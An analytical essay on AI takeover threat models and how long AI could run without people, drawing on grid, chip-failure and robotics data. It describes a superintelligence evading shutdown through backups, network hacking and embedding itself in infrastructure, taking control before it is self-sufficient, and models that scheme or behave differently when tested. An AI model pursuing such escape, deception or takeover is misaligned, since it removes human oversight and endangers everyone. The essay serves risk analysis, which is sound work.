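This conclusion is reasonable for the AI of 2026, but it goes further than the study supports for later systems. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. Developers are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen models scheme and deceive. Vermeer opposed shutting down AI development as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits, but he supported research on AI safety.

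Some critics object that the study covers only three known threats, while a superintelligence might find others. Nobody can test this objection, and it is not evidence that an undiscovered weapon exists. But it does mean the study can show little about a system that can invent a new threat.

Critics make the better objection that an AI might take control before it could survive without people. The study imagines an AI that tries to kill everyone while people still control the world, but conquerors seldom start that way. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day or so. An AI might likewise take control by killing relatively few people, or none. It could then have people build the robots that would replace them, and take as long as it liked to cause extinction if that was still its goal.

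The Dutch surrendered partly because a much stronger army was already in their country, so an AI would need some comparable threat. But the objection doesn't depend on this example. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, distinguishes extinction from a loss of control in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The paper also considers a scenario in which AI confines humanity to something like a wildlife refuge. Extinction requires AI to be able to operate without people, but the RAND study gives no reason to think that either of these other outcomes does.

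### Partners for as long as both are needed

If an AI could become self-sufficient later, the remaining hope is that it would value people in the meantime, or that people would see its independence coming and prevent it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue for both in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay in the magazine *Noema*.

Richards and colleagues reject the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. Plants that spread rapidly in the Late Devonian probably helped to cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, and many of their victims were likely more intelligent than plants. One species destroys another by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the climate or habitat. Richards and colleagues think none of these applies to AI at present. AI does not compete with people for resources,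 because people supply its energy, raw materials and chips. It cannot hunt anyone, and people decide how much energy it uses.

They conclude that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, because its existence would depend on people as much as ours depends on oxygen-producing plants. They expect what biologists call mutualism, a relationship in which two species benefit each other.

The comparison with plants is less comforting than it sounds, because people need plants for oxygen and food but have still cleared forests on an enormous scale. Mutualism can also end. Farmers kept horses for centuries and fed them well, but the number of working horses collapsed when tractors could do the job, without any need for hostility toward horses. AI companies are trying to automate the work that makes people useful to AI, so the relationship may be less stable than one between two species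 that can't redesign themselves.

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock writes that a superintelligence would have little reason to get rid of people, since they already work day and night to build its power stations, chip factories and data centres. But if it did grow tired of them, he writes, it could wait a hundred years while they built robots to run the factories and let AI manage everything else, then switch itself off and leave the world dark.

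Stock doesn't believe in such doomsday stories and offers this one to test whether they are plausible. Its weak point is the hundred-year wait. Developers replace their models every few months, so an AI that waited that long might be retrained or overtaken by a rival with other goals. However, the story shows that dependence can change direction, because by the end people rely on AI for their survival more than AI relies on them.

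### Would people stop AI on the way?

Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence might decide people were unnecessary if machines ran all of mining, shipping, power generation and chipmaking. They think this is a long way off because robotics advances more slowly than software. They also regard each major step towards it as a checkpoint where people could intervene. Other checkpoints would come when governments considered building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, or when companies wanted to expand AI's energy supply. They respond to the worry that AI could manipulate people into helping it by arguing that society can train people and develop software to resist manipulation, as it already does against fraudulent emails.

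Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this argument as follows. A dangerous superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, let it gain access to weapons of mass destruction and failed to shut it down. People could intervene at each of these checkpoints, so they can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

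Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the checkpoints would help once a superintelligence existed. It could earn money on financial markets, hack into military networks, and keep backups in many places. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

These are good reasons to doubt that withholding permission would be enough. But they don't show that a superintelligence could do without human labour. Even with money and stolen passwords, it would need people to mine ore and repair turbines until robots could. The reply is also weaker for human-level AI, which might not be able to outwit the people trying to shut it down.

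Swoboda and colleagues think the best checkpoint is the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. To use it, people would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop. In 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to pause work on the most powerful AI models for six months, and none did. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers also rely heavily on tests before release, but models may behave differently when tested.

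An economy filling with robots would be easier to notice than an AI's hidden goal, but people who noticed would still have to agree on what to do. Another RAND paper, on combining AI and robotics, found no straightforward rules that would limit risky combinations of capabilities without hindering innovation. Each new automated mine or factory would probably look like a modest improvement on the one before, and a country that refused it would fall behind.

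Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could lead to a ban on AI if they were large, clearly caused by AI and hard to prevent with a small fix. The *Hindenburg* disaster helped end the use of passenger airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, and nobody has banned cars or most polluting machines.

The AI incidents of 2026 do not meet these conditions well. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and took information from its database. The Los Angeles Times column blames OpenAI, which had deliberately disabled safeguards, and argues that people could control such systems if they took the trouble. That may be true, but it also makes a ban less likely, because people who blame an accident on carelessness may ask only for more care. And if people were careless at this checkpoint, they may be careless at later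 ones.

People could also pass a checkpoint without noticing it. Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked with Moon on a mathematical model of how people lose control of collective decisions, describes this danger in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). AI systems could replace people in a decision or join the group that makes it. They could also leave the final choice to people but select the options. A government deciding whether to automate its power stations, for example, might choose freely from a list written by an AI without knowing which options had been left out.

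Removing AI once thousands of institutions use it could be very costly, so Boudreaux recommends tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI handles. A steady fall in overrides could be an early warning, but it could also mean that the recommendations have improved.

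## How long AI would run without people

The dependence argument is stronger the sooner AI would stop without people. Suppose everyone vanished today and left all the machines running. No AI has prepared for this, and none controls robots that could make repairs. Electricity would fail first, probably within a day. Most chips could work for years longer if something kept powering and cooling them.

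### The first day on the grid

An electricity grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to produce almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. If supply falls too far behind, the generators slow down, and automatic devices disconnect them to prevent damage. That reduces supply further, so one failure can cause many more.

Texas nearly lost its whole power grid in February 2021, when a winter storm raised demand and disabled power plants at the same time. The state could not generate enough power and had to disconnect customers (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). The grid's operator later said the grid had been less than five minutes from a total blackout. With nobody in the control room, it would probably have collapsed.

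Nobody has measured how long a whole country's power stations would run without staff. The most detailed estimates come from *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, a column in which SDStaff Una, an engineer, answered a newspaper reader by drawing on months in power-plant control rooms and conversations with plant operators. The column was written when coal supplied about half of US electricity. For solar power there is only an unsourced remark in National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013).

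| Power source | What would probably stop it | Estimated time unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Empty fuel bunkers or an unanswered alarm | 12 to 18 hours |
| Gas | Falling pressure in the pipeline | 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear | A fault that requires an operator | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment failure | Days or weeks |
| Solar with batteries, separate from the grid | Worn or broken equipment | Days, weeks or possibly years |

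Most of these plants would stop long before they ran out of fuel. US power stations held enough coal for about 110 days in September 2026, according to the *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026) from the EIA, the government's energy statistics agency. But the coal is piled outdoors, and people drive the bulldozers that push it onto a conveyor. The bunkers inside hold enough for 8 to 24 hours. Una also found that an operator at a coal plant typically has to answer a critical alarm every one to three hours. A nuclear plant can go about 500 days between refuellings, but the two operators Una asked expected it to run unattended for a week at most.

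Gas plants keep almost no fuel in reserve. They need gas from the pipeline as they burn it because they cannot easily store it on site, according to the *2013 Special Reliability Assessment* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. In a more recent assessment, quoted by Power Magazine, NERC called local stockpiles "infeasible or prohibitively costly". Some pipeline equipment runs on electricity, so a blackout could also cut off gas to other power stations.

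The grid would fail before many power plants did. Una expected scattered blackouts within four to six hours and a blackout across most of the United States and Canada within 24. In August 2003, a blackout shut down more than 265 power plants within a few hours even though they were staffed. Operators isolated one working area in western New York and later used it to restart the rest.

These estimates assume that nobody is at the controls. An AI with access to the control rooms could answer alarms, disconnect empty cities and keep a few reliable plants connected to its data centres. Una's milder scenario, in which staff have time to prepare, gives a rough idea of how long the power might then last. Nuclear plants might run for a year or more before they needed fuel, and dams until an essential part wore out. Coal plants would still need someone to move the coal. A collapse within a day is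 therefore a reasonable forecast for an AI taken by surprise, but not for one that already ran the grid.

### A data centre with its own power

When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre going for several minutes while its diesel generators start. National Geographic estimates that most backup generators would last only one or two days with nobody to refill the tanks and check the oil. Large data centres may last longer than the hospitals and military bases in that article, since they often have spare generators and more fuel. A data centre could also, in principle, stretch two days of diesel to nearly three weeks by switching off nine tenths of its chips and the generators it no longer needed.

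Solar panels would remove the need for fuel, but a large site needs a great many of them. Suppose that a data centre uses 100 megawatts around the clock and that its panels produce, on average, a quarter of their maximum output. It then needs 400 megawatts of panels. To get through 16 hours with little sun, its batteries must hold

100 MW × 16 h = 1,600 MWh.

These round numbers do not allow for winter and cloudy weeks, which would raise both requirements. Most existing solar farms would not help, because their equipment shuts down when the grid does, so a data centre would need a system designed to run without the grid.

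A single server is much easier to supply with power. One with eight leading AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts, so on the same assumptions it needs 40 kilowatts of solar panels, which would fit on the roof of a large barn. It also needs about as much battery capacity as two or three electric cars have. A server like this can run at least one copy of many large models.

A data centre with its own solar power would therefore avoid the first two failures, of the fuel supply and the grid. It could then run only as long as its equipment lasted. Solar panels usually lose less than 1% of their output a year, but batteries and the electronics that connect them often need replacing after 10 to 15 years. Those figures come from sites that people maintain. Without people, dirt, storms or one failed switch could end the supply much earlier.

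### Cooling and networks

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Air cannot remove that heat fast enough when a rack of servers draws more than roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026). AI racks now commonly exceed that level, so many data centres pump liquid past the chips.

A rough calculation shows how little time a failed cooling system leaves. Suppose that a 30-kilowatt rack shares 100 kilograms of water with nothing else, and that the system stops carrying heat away from that water. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,200 joules, so the water warms by one degree every

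(100 × 4,200) / 30,000 = 14 seconds,

or by 30 degrees in seven minutes. The amount of water is invented, but the answer would still be minutes if it were several times larger. Chips slow down and then switch off when they get too hot, so a broken pump would probably stop them without destroying them. But they would stay off until something repaired the pump. An AI could reduce this danger by running only a few servers in each rack.

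Network equipment fails less often. At the Chinese company Alibaba, 0.057% of the links between servers and their switches fail each month, and 0.051% of the switches crash or have a critical error, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). If nobody repaired anything, about 0.7% of the links and 0.6% of the switches would be lost in a year. One dead switch can cut off a whole rack, so Alibaba connects each server to two switches.

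Connections between data centres would be more fragile. Long-distance cables need amplifiers along the route, and most of these run on the local grid, with limited backup power. Copies of an AI in different cities could therefore lose contact within days, even if each data centre had plenty of solar power.

### How quickly chips fail

If a fraction f of chips fails each year and nobody replaces them, the share still working after t years is

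S = (1 − f)ᵗ.

David Bader, a data scientist quoted in *How long can Big Tech's AI bet really last?* (2025), puts the annual failure rate of AI chips at about 9%. At that rate, 91% would still work after one year and 62% (0.91⁵) after five. Half would have failed after a little over seven years.

Meta's records give a similar number, though they measure something slightly different. While the company trained its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, faulty chips and faults in their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). If each interruption had meant one dead chip, the yearly loss would have been

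(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%.

Many of those chips probably worked again after a restart, so the rate of permanent loss was likely lower. Using the paper's percentages instead of its counts also gives fewer faulty chips, which would lower the result to about 8%.

The best long record of chip failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee from 2012 to 2019. Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, studied 19,319 of its older chips. Of these, 4,220 (22%) failed in use, with failures peaking at around three and a half years. The others were still working when their records ended, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted.

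Cooling made a large difference to how long the chips lasted. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads from the survival curves that more than 95% of the chips in the lowest part of each cabinet survived three years. After six years, the share surviving was above 90% in the best positions and a little over 60% in the worst, or yearly losses of roughly 2% to 8%.

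IBM fared worse, with hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many of the failures required repair by the manufacturer (*ReviveMoE*, 2026). The table shows what would remain at different failure rates without repairs.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly loss | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's best-cooled chips | 2% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| Bader's estimate | 9% | 91% | 62% | 39% |
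| IBM's lower rate | 22% | 78% | 30% | 9% |
| IBM's higher rate | 46% | 54% | 5% | 0.2% |

The loss rates for Titan and IBM rest on measurements, but the shares left after ten years are projections that assume f never changes. Titan shows why that assumption is risky. Its chips began to fail in 2016 because silver sulphide was corroding a small part on their circuit boards, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. The 2020 study of the same name describes three rounds of rework on the chips during Titan's life. Without people, a fault like that would have kept spreading.

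Published lifetimes are often shorter than these records suggest, partly because companies replace chips that still work. AI Impacts gives a lifetime of about five to seven years. Goedecke traced a popular claim of "three years at most" to an anonymous interview. Goedecke also notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. Newer chips do more work for the same electricity, so a company may discard old ones to save money, but an AI that could get no new chips would have reason to keep the old ones running.

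### Why a large job stops first

A job spread over thousands of chips would stop long before most of them had died. During training, the chips work in step and exchange results every few seconds, so the failure of one can halt them all. Suppose again that 9% of chips fail each year. After one day, about 99.97% of them still work, but the chance that all 16,384 chips in a job the size of Llama 3's do is

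0.91^(16,384/365) ≈ 1.5%.

Meta's team had 419 unexpected interruptions in those 54 days, or about one every three hours, and attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Software bugs and network faults caused others. The job still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software restarted it from a saved copy of its progress. Staff had to intervene in a significant way only three times.

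Newer systems fail at broadly similar rates. With eight chips to a server, the rate for Llama 3 works out at 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Meta later had a rate of 2.3 on about 32,000 chips, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with newer Nvidia B200 chips, a rate of 4.9. The three teams did not count failures in exactly the same way, and 17 is a small sample.

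At 100,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. Even if each network link lasted five years on average, the first failure among 100,000 links would come in less than half an hour, according to *MCCL* (2026). Restarting everything takes up to ten minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by dividing the chips into groups and restarting only the group with the fault.

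Better software can therefore replace some human labour, but automatic recovery usually needs healthy spare servers, which would run out if nobody repaired the broken ones. Lablup's cluster had three spares. Its automatic system retried failed jobs about every 11 minutes, and 4 of its 12 series of retries succeeded. However, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators took a server out of use. An AI that permanently stopped using its worst servers might have much less trouble with the rest.

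To run without people, an AI would need access to the controls that restart its chips and servers. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 chips at the University of Illinois over 855 days. Servers were available 99.5% of the time, but some errors cleared only after a reset or a reboot. One memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring system had alerted anyone to reset the chip. An AI could do resets and reboots remotely, but it would need a person or a robot to replace a burnt-out board.

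Existing copies of an AI would be less vulnerable than a large training run, because a copy may need only one server. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) reports measurements from Meta's research clusters, where jobs on eight chips ran for an average of 47.7 days before a failure, compared with 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips. It projects 1.8 hours for 16,384 chips and 14 minutes for 131,072, though the first figure proved too pessimistic for Llama 3. So after people vanished, AIs with a power supply might lose the ability to train very large new models years before the last copies stopped.

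### Where new chips come from

To replace its losses, an AI would need the worldwide supply chain that Heninger stresses. Its main steps are these:

| Step | What happens | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz | Miners extract very pure quartz for the crucibles that hold molten silicon | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, both with mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina |
| Wafers | Factories grow silicon crystals and slice them into thin discs | Shin-Etsu, SUMCO, GlobalWafers, Siltronic and SK Siltron |
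| Lithography | Machines print tiny circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML in the Netherlands, with mirrors from Zeiss in Germany |
| Fabrication | Factories build up the circuits layer by layer | TSMC in Taiwan, followed by Samsung and Intel |
| Memory | Factories make fast memory chips and stack them | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Packaging | Machines join processors and memory into a finished unit | TSMC and a small number of others |

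A wafer typically spends about three months in a fabrication plant and goes through more than a thousand operations. One of ASML's machines weighs well over 100 tonnes and contains about 100,000 parts, many from specialised suppliers. The plants also need a steady supply of extremely pure gases, water and chemicals. If any essential step stopped for good, the plants would stop producing finished chips once stocks ran out.

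Chip production would stop when the grid failed. The Texas storm of 2021 forced Samsung to shut its chip plant in Austin, and the plant took more than a month to return to normal, although its staff, suppliers and customers were all still there. A power failure may also ruin wafers that are halfway through production.

An AI could settle for older chip designs, which more companies can make because they do not need extreme ultraviolet light. These chips would do less work for the same electricity, but a patient AI might accept that. Simpler chips would shorten the supply chain, but the AI would still need wafers, pure chemicals and working factories. A stockpile of finished chips would be of little use to an AI that could not install them.

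### Surviving on a few machines or growing

An AI that only had to survive could run on this stock of chips for a long time. If it had a million chips and a reliable power supply, and lost 9% of the chips a year, the formula gives about 390,000 left after ten years and 9,000 after fifty. No records cover anything close to fifty years, and wear would probably make the real number much lower. But Oak Ridge found that failures rose with heat and use, so an AI could preserve most of its chips by leaving them switched off until it needed them.

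The surviving chips would also be scattered across servers. If chips failed at the same rate and independently of each other, 62% would still work after five years, but only about 2% of eight-chip servers would have all eight working. That would be a serious problem for an AI that needed a whole server. But about 86% of the servers would still have at least four working chips, so an AI that could run on half a server would lose far less.

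Growth would be much harder. AIs running on a million chips and losing 9% of them a year would need 90,000 new chips annually to maintain that number, and more to expand. Without replacing any chips, they could still run 82% more copies after a year if they halved the number of chips each copy needed. But they would have to keep making such savings indefinitely to make up for the continuing loss of chips.

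How much an AI depends on people varies with its goals, because losing the chip industry would set back some goals much more than others. An AI whose goals required ever more computing would lose nearly everything it wanted if people vanished before machines could replace them. An AI that wanted only to keep one small system running might lose very little, provided it had prepared a power supply. It could outlast humanity by years, though it would not be self-sufficient.

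There is little good evidence about how long AI would take to become fully self-sufficient. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need, from self-repair and energy supply to the manufacture of its own hardware, and concludes that mastering them all could take more than a century, though human help could speed this up considerably. The ratings of how difficult each technology would be are a weak basis for a forecast, because they come from language models, including ChatGPT, which also helped to draw up the list. Cotra's expectation of self-sufficient AI within ten years is a personal judgement. The failure records show how fast an AI's existing hardware would decay, but not how soon the AI could build more.

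## Whether robots could replace the people AI needs

An AI might survive for years on old chips, but to replace them it would need workers in mines, power stations and chip factories. Without people, machines would have to do that work. Forecasts of when they could do all of it differ by decades.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation for the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debated when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee writes about AI, self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra repeated her view that self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in Planned Obsolescence she wrote that it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

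Lee has seen working robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he wrote that Starship's small wheeled delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though Lee thinks the hardware needed no breakthrough. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but he expects them to take years more to replace most taxis. Humanoid robots have further to go. Once a prototype can do everything a human body can, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

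Cotra expects shorter delays because AI companies and chipmakers are keen to automate and do not have to win over the public. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Starship and Waymo, which operate on public streets, are therefore imperfect comparisons. But Lee also suspects that maintenance and thin profits slowed Starship, and those problems would affect a robot in a mine too.

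### Brains or bodies

Humanoid robots exist but are not yet very useful, and Cotra and Lee disagree about why. Cotra leans towards blaming poor control, as she does for the slow progress of self-driving cars. If she is right, a better AI model could make every robot already built more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, so robots would need better bodies as well as a better model.

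The history of remote control supports Cotra. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since used such machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. If a machine does skilled work under a person's control, its body is good enough for that work, so Binder expects an AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate robots as well. However, people also maintained those machines, so Lee's doubts about repair remain.

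AI is quickly getting better at controlling robots. By one measure, language models' physical skill when connected to robots doubles every two months, according to Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), the Spanish version of an Economist editorial. The English version, The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact*, adds that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

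Demonstration videos are poor evidence of what robots can do. Newman (2026) warns in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. In *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, the Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black (2026) adds that a person with a remote control is usually behind the scenes.

Long factory trials are more informative. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a humanoid robot loaded 90,000 metal parts in eleven months, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. It worked for just over 1,250 hours, loading about one part every 50 seconds, and did only that operation, in an area prepared for it.

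City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* describes about a dozen humanoid robots at a Chinese bearing factory. They take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, and succeed just over 98% of the time. At 98%, each robot would fail about once every half-hour. The robots worked about 1,000 hours in a year, which is about half of what one full-time employee works if that figure is the total for all of them.

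Another model, AgiBot's G2, ran for 140 hours without a break on an electronics line and succeeded 99.9% of the time, according to IIoT World. But the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese manufacturer, considers humanoids in Chinese factories "only half as efficient as humans", according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Poor control and a poor body can both make a robot slow, and none of these results shows which is the problem.

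### Hands and touch

Lee's doubts about robot bodies start with the hands. A person picking up something fragile judges how much force to use largely by touch, using about 17,000 receptors in the skin of each hand. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that the billions of dollars companies may be spending on training will not make today's humanoids dexterous. According to Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, his argument is that robots lack even the sensors to record what a skilled hand feels, so they have no suitable data to learn from.

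Robot hands have improved since Brooks wrote that in September 2025. The best now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, a reprint of an Economist briefing. City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* reported that a spin-off of AgiBot has launched a hand that senses touch over its whole surface, and has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds. So the missing sensors are becoming available, though companies still have to collect the data and train robots on it.

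Robots may also not need hands as good as ours. Binder notes that amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. A factory can mount a tool directly on a robot's arm. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most tasks, though the world's machines might first need bigger knobs. Poor hands would therefore be a smaller problem in a factory designed for robots than in the factories an AI would inherit if people suddenly vanished.

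### Durability, repair and price

Lee also worries about how long a robot lasts. He contrasts the human body, which can work for decades and heals when it is cut, with a prototype robot that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, few businesses will want it.

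When output is constant, the number of robots in working order is the number made each year multiplied by the years each one lasts. If factories make 10,000 a year and each lasts a week, the number working is

10,000 × 7/365 ≈ 190.

The same arithmetic gives the output needed to keep 100 million robots working:

| How long each robot lasts | Number working if factories make 10,000 a year | Yearly output needed to keep 100 million working |
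|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 190 | 5.2 billion |
| 1 year | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 5 years | 50,000 | 20 million |
| 10 years | 100,000 | 10 million |

The world makes fewer than 100 million cars and trucks a year. Maintaining a population of 100 million robots looks feasible if each lasts five years, since that would mean building 20 million a year, but it is out of the question if each lasts a week, since that would mean building about 5 billion.

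Repair would help if it took less work than it saved. If a robot works 100 hours between failures and each repair takes another robot 10 hours, the robots spend about a tenth of their time repairing one another. If each repair took more than 100 hours, they could not keep up.

Little public evidence shows how long humanoid robots last. Agility's Digit robots have worked more than 65,000 hours across all customers, according to IIoT World, but that equals only about seven and a half years of continuous work by one machine. Reflex, an American robot maker, wants its joints to survive 20 million bends, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные*. A joint that bent every five seconds nonstop would reach that number in a little over three years.

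Batteries are a smaller problem. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while factory shifts last eight to twelve, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, but a robot can swap its battery in minutes. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* also lists reliability and safety among the requirements that hold humanoids back, and those are harder to fix.

Industrial robots rarely break, but the conveyors, grippers and other equipment around them often do. The Robot Report cites research in which a robot and its equipment ran for an average of 87 minutes before something failed, and worked 88% of the time. These figures imply an average stop of about 12 minutes. Someone or something has to clear each fault, which supports Lee's expectation that people and robots will keep working side by side.

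Price is a weaker objection than durability to the idea that robots could replace people. Hindustan Times reported that the average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72% in two years, from about $82,600 in 2023. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) cites the market research company IDC for a worldwide average of $29,600, down from $37,000. Brooks, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), thinks machines that do physical work might eventually become four times cheaper, but that their prices cannot fall exponentially as those of computer chips did. Unitree's average price has already fallen by a factor of 3.6, though sales of smaller models probably explain part of that.

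Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. Today's robots fall far short of that. A robot that was half as fast as a person and worked only as many hours as BMW's did would take about a year and a half to pay for itself, even without repair bills.

### How fast the number of robots could grow

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies are making. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100, another of more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry group's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The count of more than 22,000 is from the market research company Counterpoint, which recorded more than 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破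 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, companies would ship about 64,000 a year.

If output starts at R robots a year and doubles every d years, the total made after t years is

N = (R × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1).

The table shows how long it would take to make 100 million robots, the low end of the range Lee mentions, if none broke down.

| Output doubles every | Starting from 10,000 a year | Starting from 64,000 a year |
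|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 years | 5.5 years |
| 1 year | 13 years | 10 years |
| 2 years | 24 years | 18 years |

Counterpoint's count for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier, which means it doubled about every six months. IDC forecasts 750,000 humanoids in 2030, which implies doubling roughly once a year from now on. At that pace the total would reach 100 million around the end of 2036, when factories would be making about 70 million robots a year, roughly as many as the world makes cars. Cotra's ten years end a little earlier, in the first quarter of 2036.

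Lee agrees that such trends are fairly predictable once a product works. He does not think this trend has begun, because he doubts that today's humanoids work well enough to start it. Shipment figures give his view some support. More than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026*. IT之家 reported that factories and warehouses were still only testing them.

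Humanoids are also a small part of robotics. According to MERICS, China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025 and 556,000 industrial robots, most of which were fixed machines built for one purpose. Those machines will probably do much of the work in any automated economy, and the disagreement is about the remaining tasks.

### Unwritten know-how

Even perfect robots would have to know how to do the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears and leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings keep a particular machine working properly. Heninger cites the same kind of knowledge to argue that an AI could not safely do without people.

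Cotra replies that AI could learn these skills while the experts are still at work. Companies would have reason to train it, since the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC already struggles to meet demand for AI chips. She also expects AI to become much better at unfamiliar tasks. It could read textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee is not sure that companies would gain much by automating this work. He supposes that machines already do most routine tasks in a chip factory and that people mainly repair the machines. Collier points out that a shortage of trained workers makes it hard to build new chip factories in the United States, so an AI with their skills could be very valuable. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable.

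Cotra's argument is stronger for chip factories, because companies will have a financial incentive to record and automate what their experts know. It is weaker for the thousands of obscure suppliers behind those factories, where Collier sees less incentive to do this and Cotra relies on general-purpose robots to learn the jobs. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* predicts that chip production will be automated after AI software, and with longer delays. Until then, suddenly losing the experts would be as bad for AI as Lee imagines.

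### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. A robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than a humanoid, and it may need a person only to bring it parts or fix it. The remaining tasks can take a surprisingly long time to automate. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

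In a November 2026 experiment, six humanoid robots worked in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours and handled 1,730 tasks. Neely (2026) reports in *Automation exception logs (robotics)* that four finished the shift, one could not stock shelves, and one walked out of the shop after it met a full rubbish bin it couldn't get around. City News Service expects humanoids to need at least eight more years before they can do highly technical work in car factories, such as assembling wiring.

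Binder thinks leftover tasks would hardly slow an economy that still had people in it, because workers whose jobs had disappeared could do them. If people must do a share s of the work, output can grow by a factor of

1 / s

before workers run short. That is 20-fold if they do 5%, and 100-fold if they do 1%.

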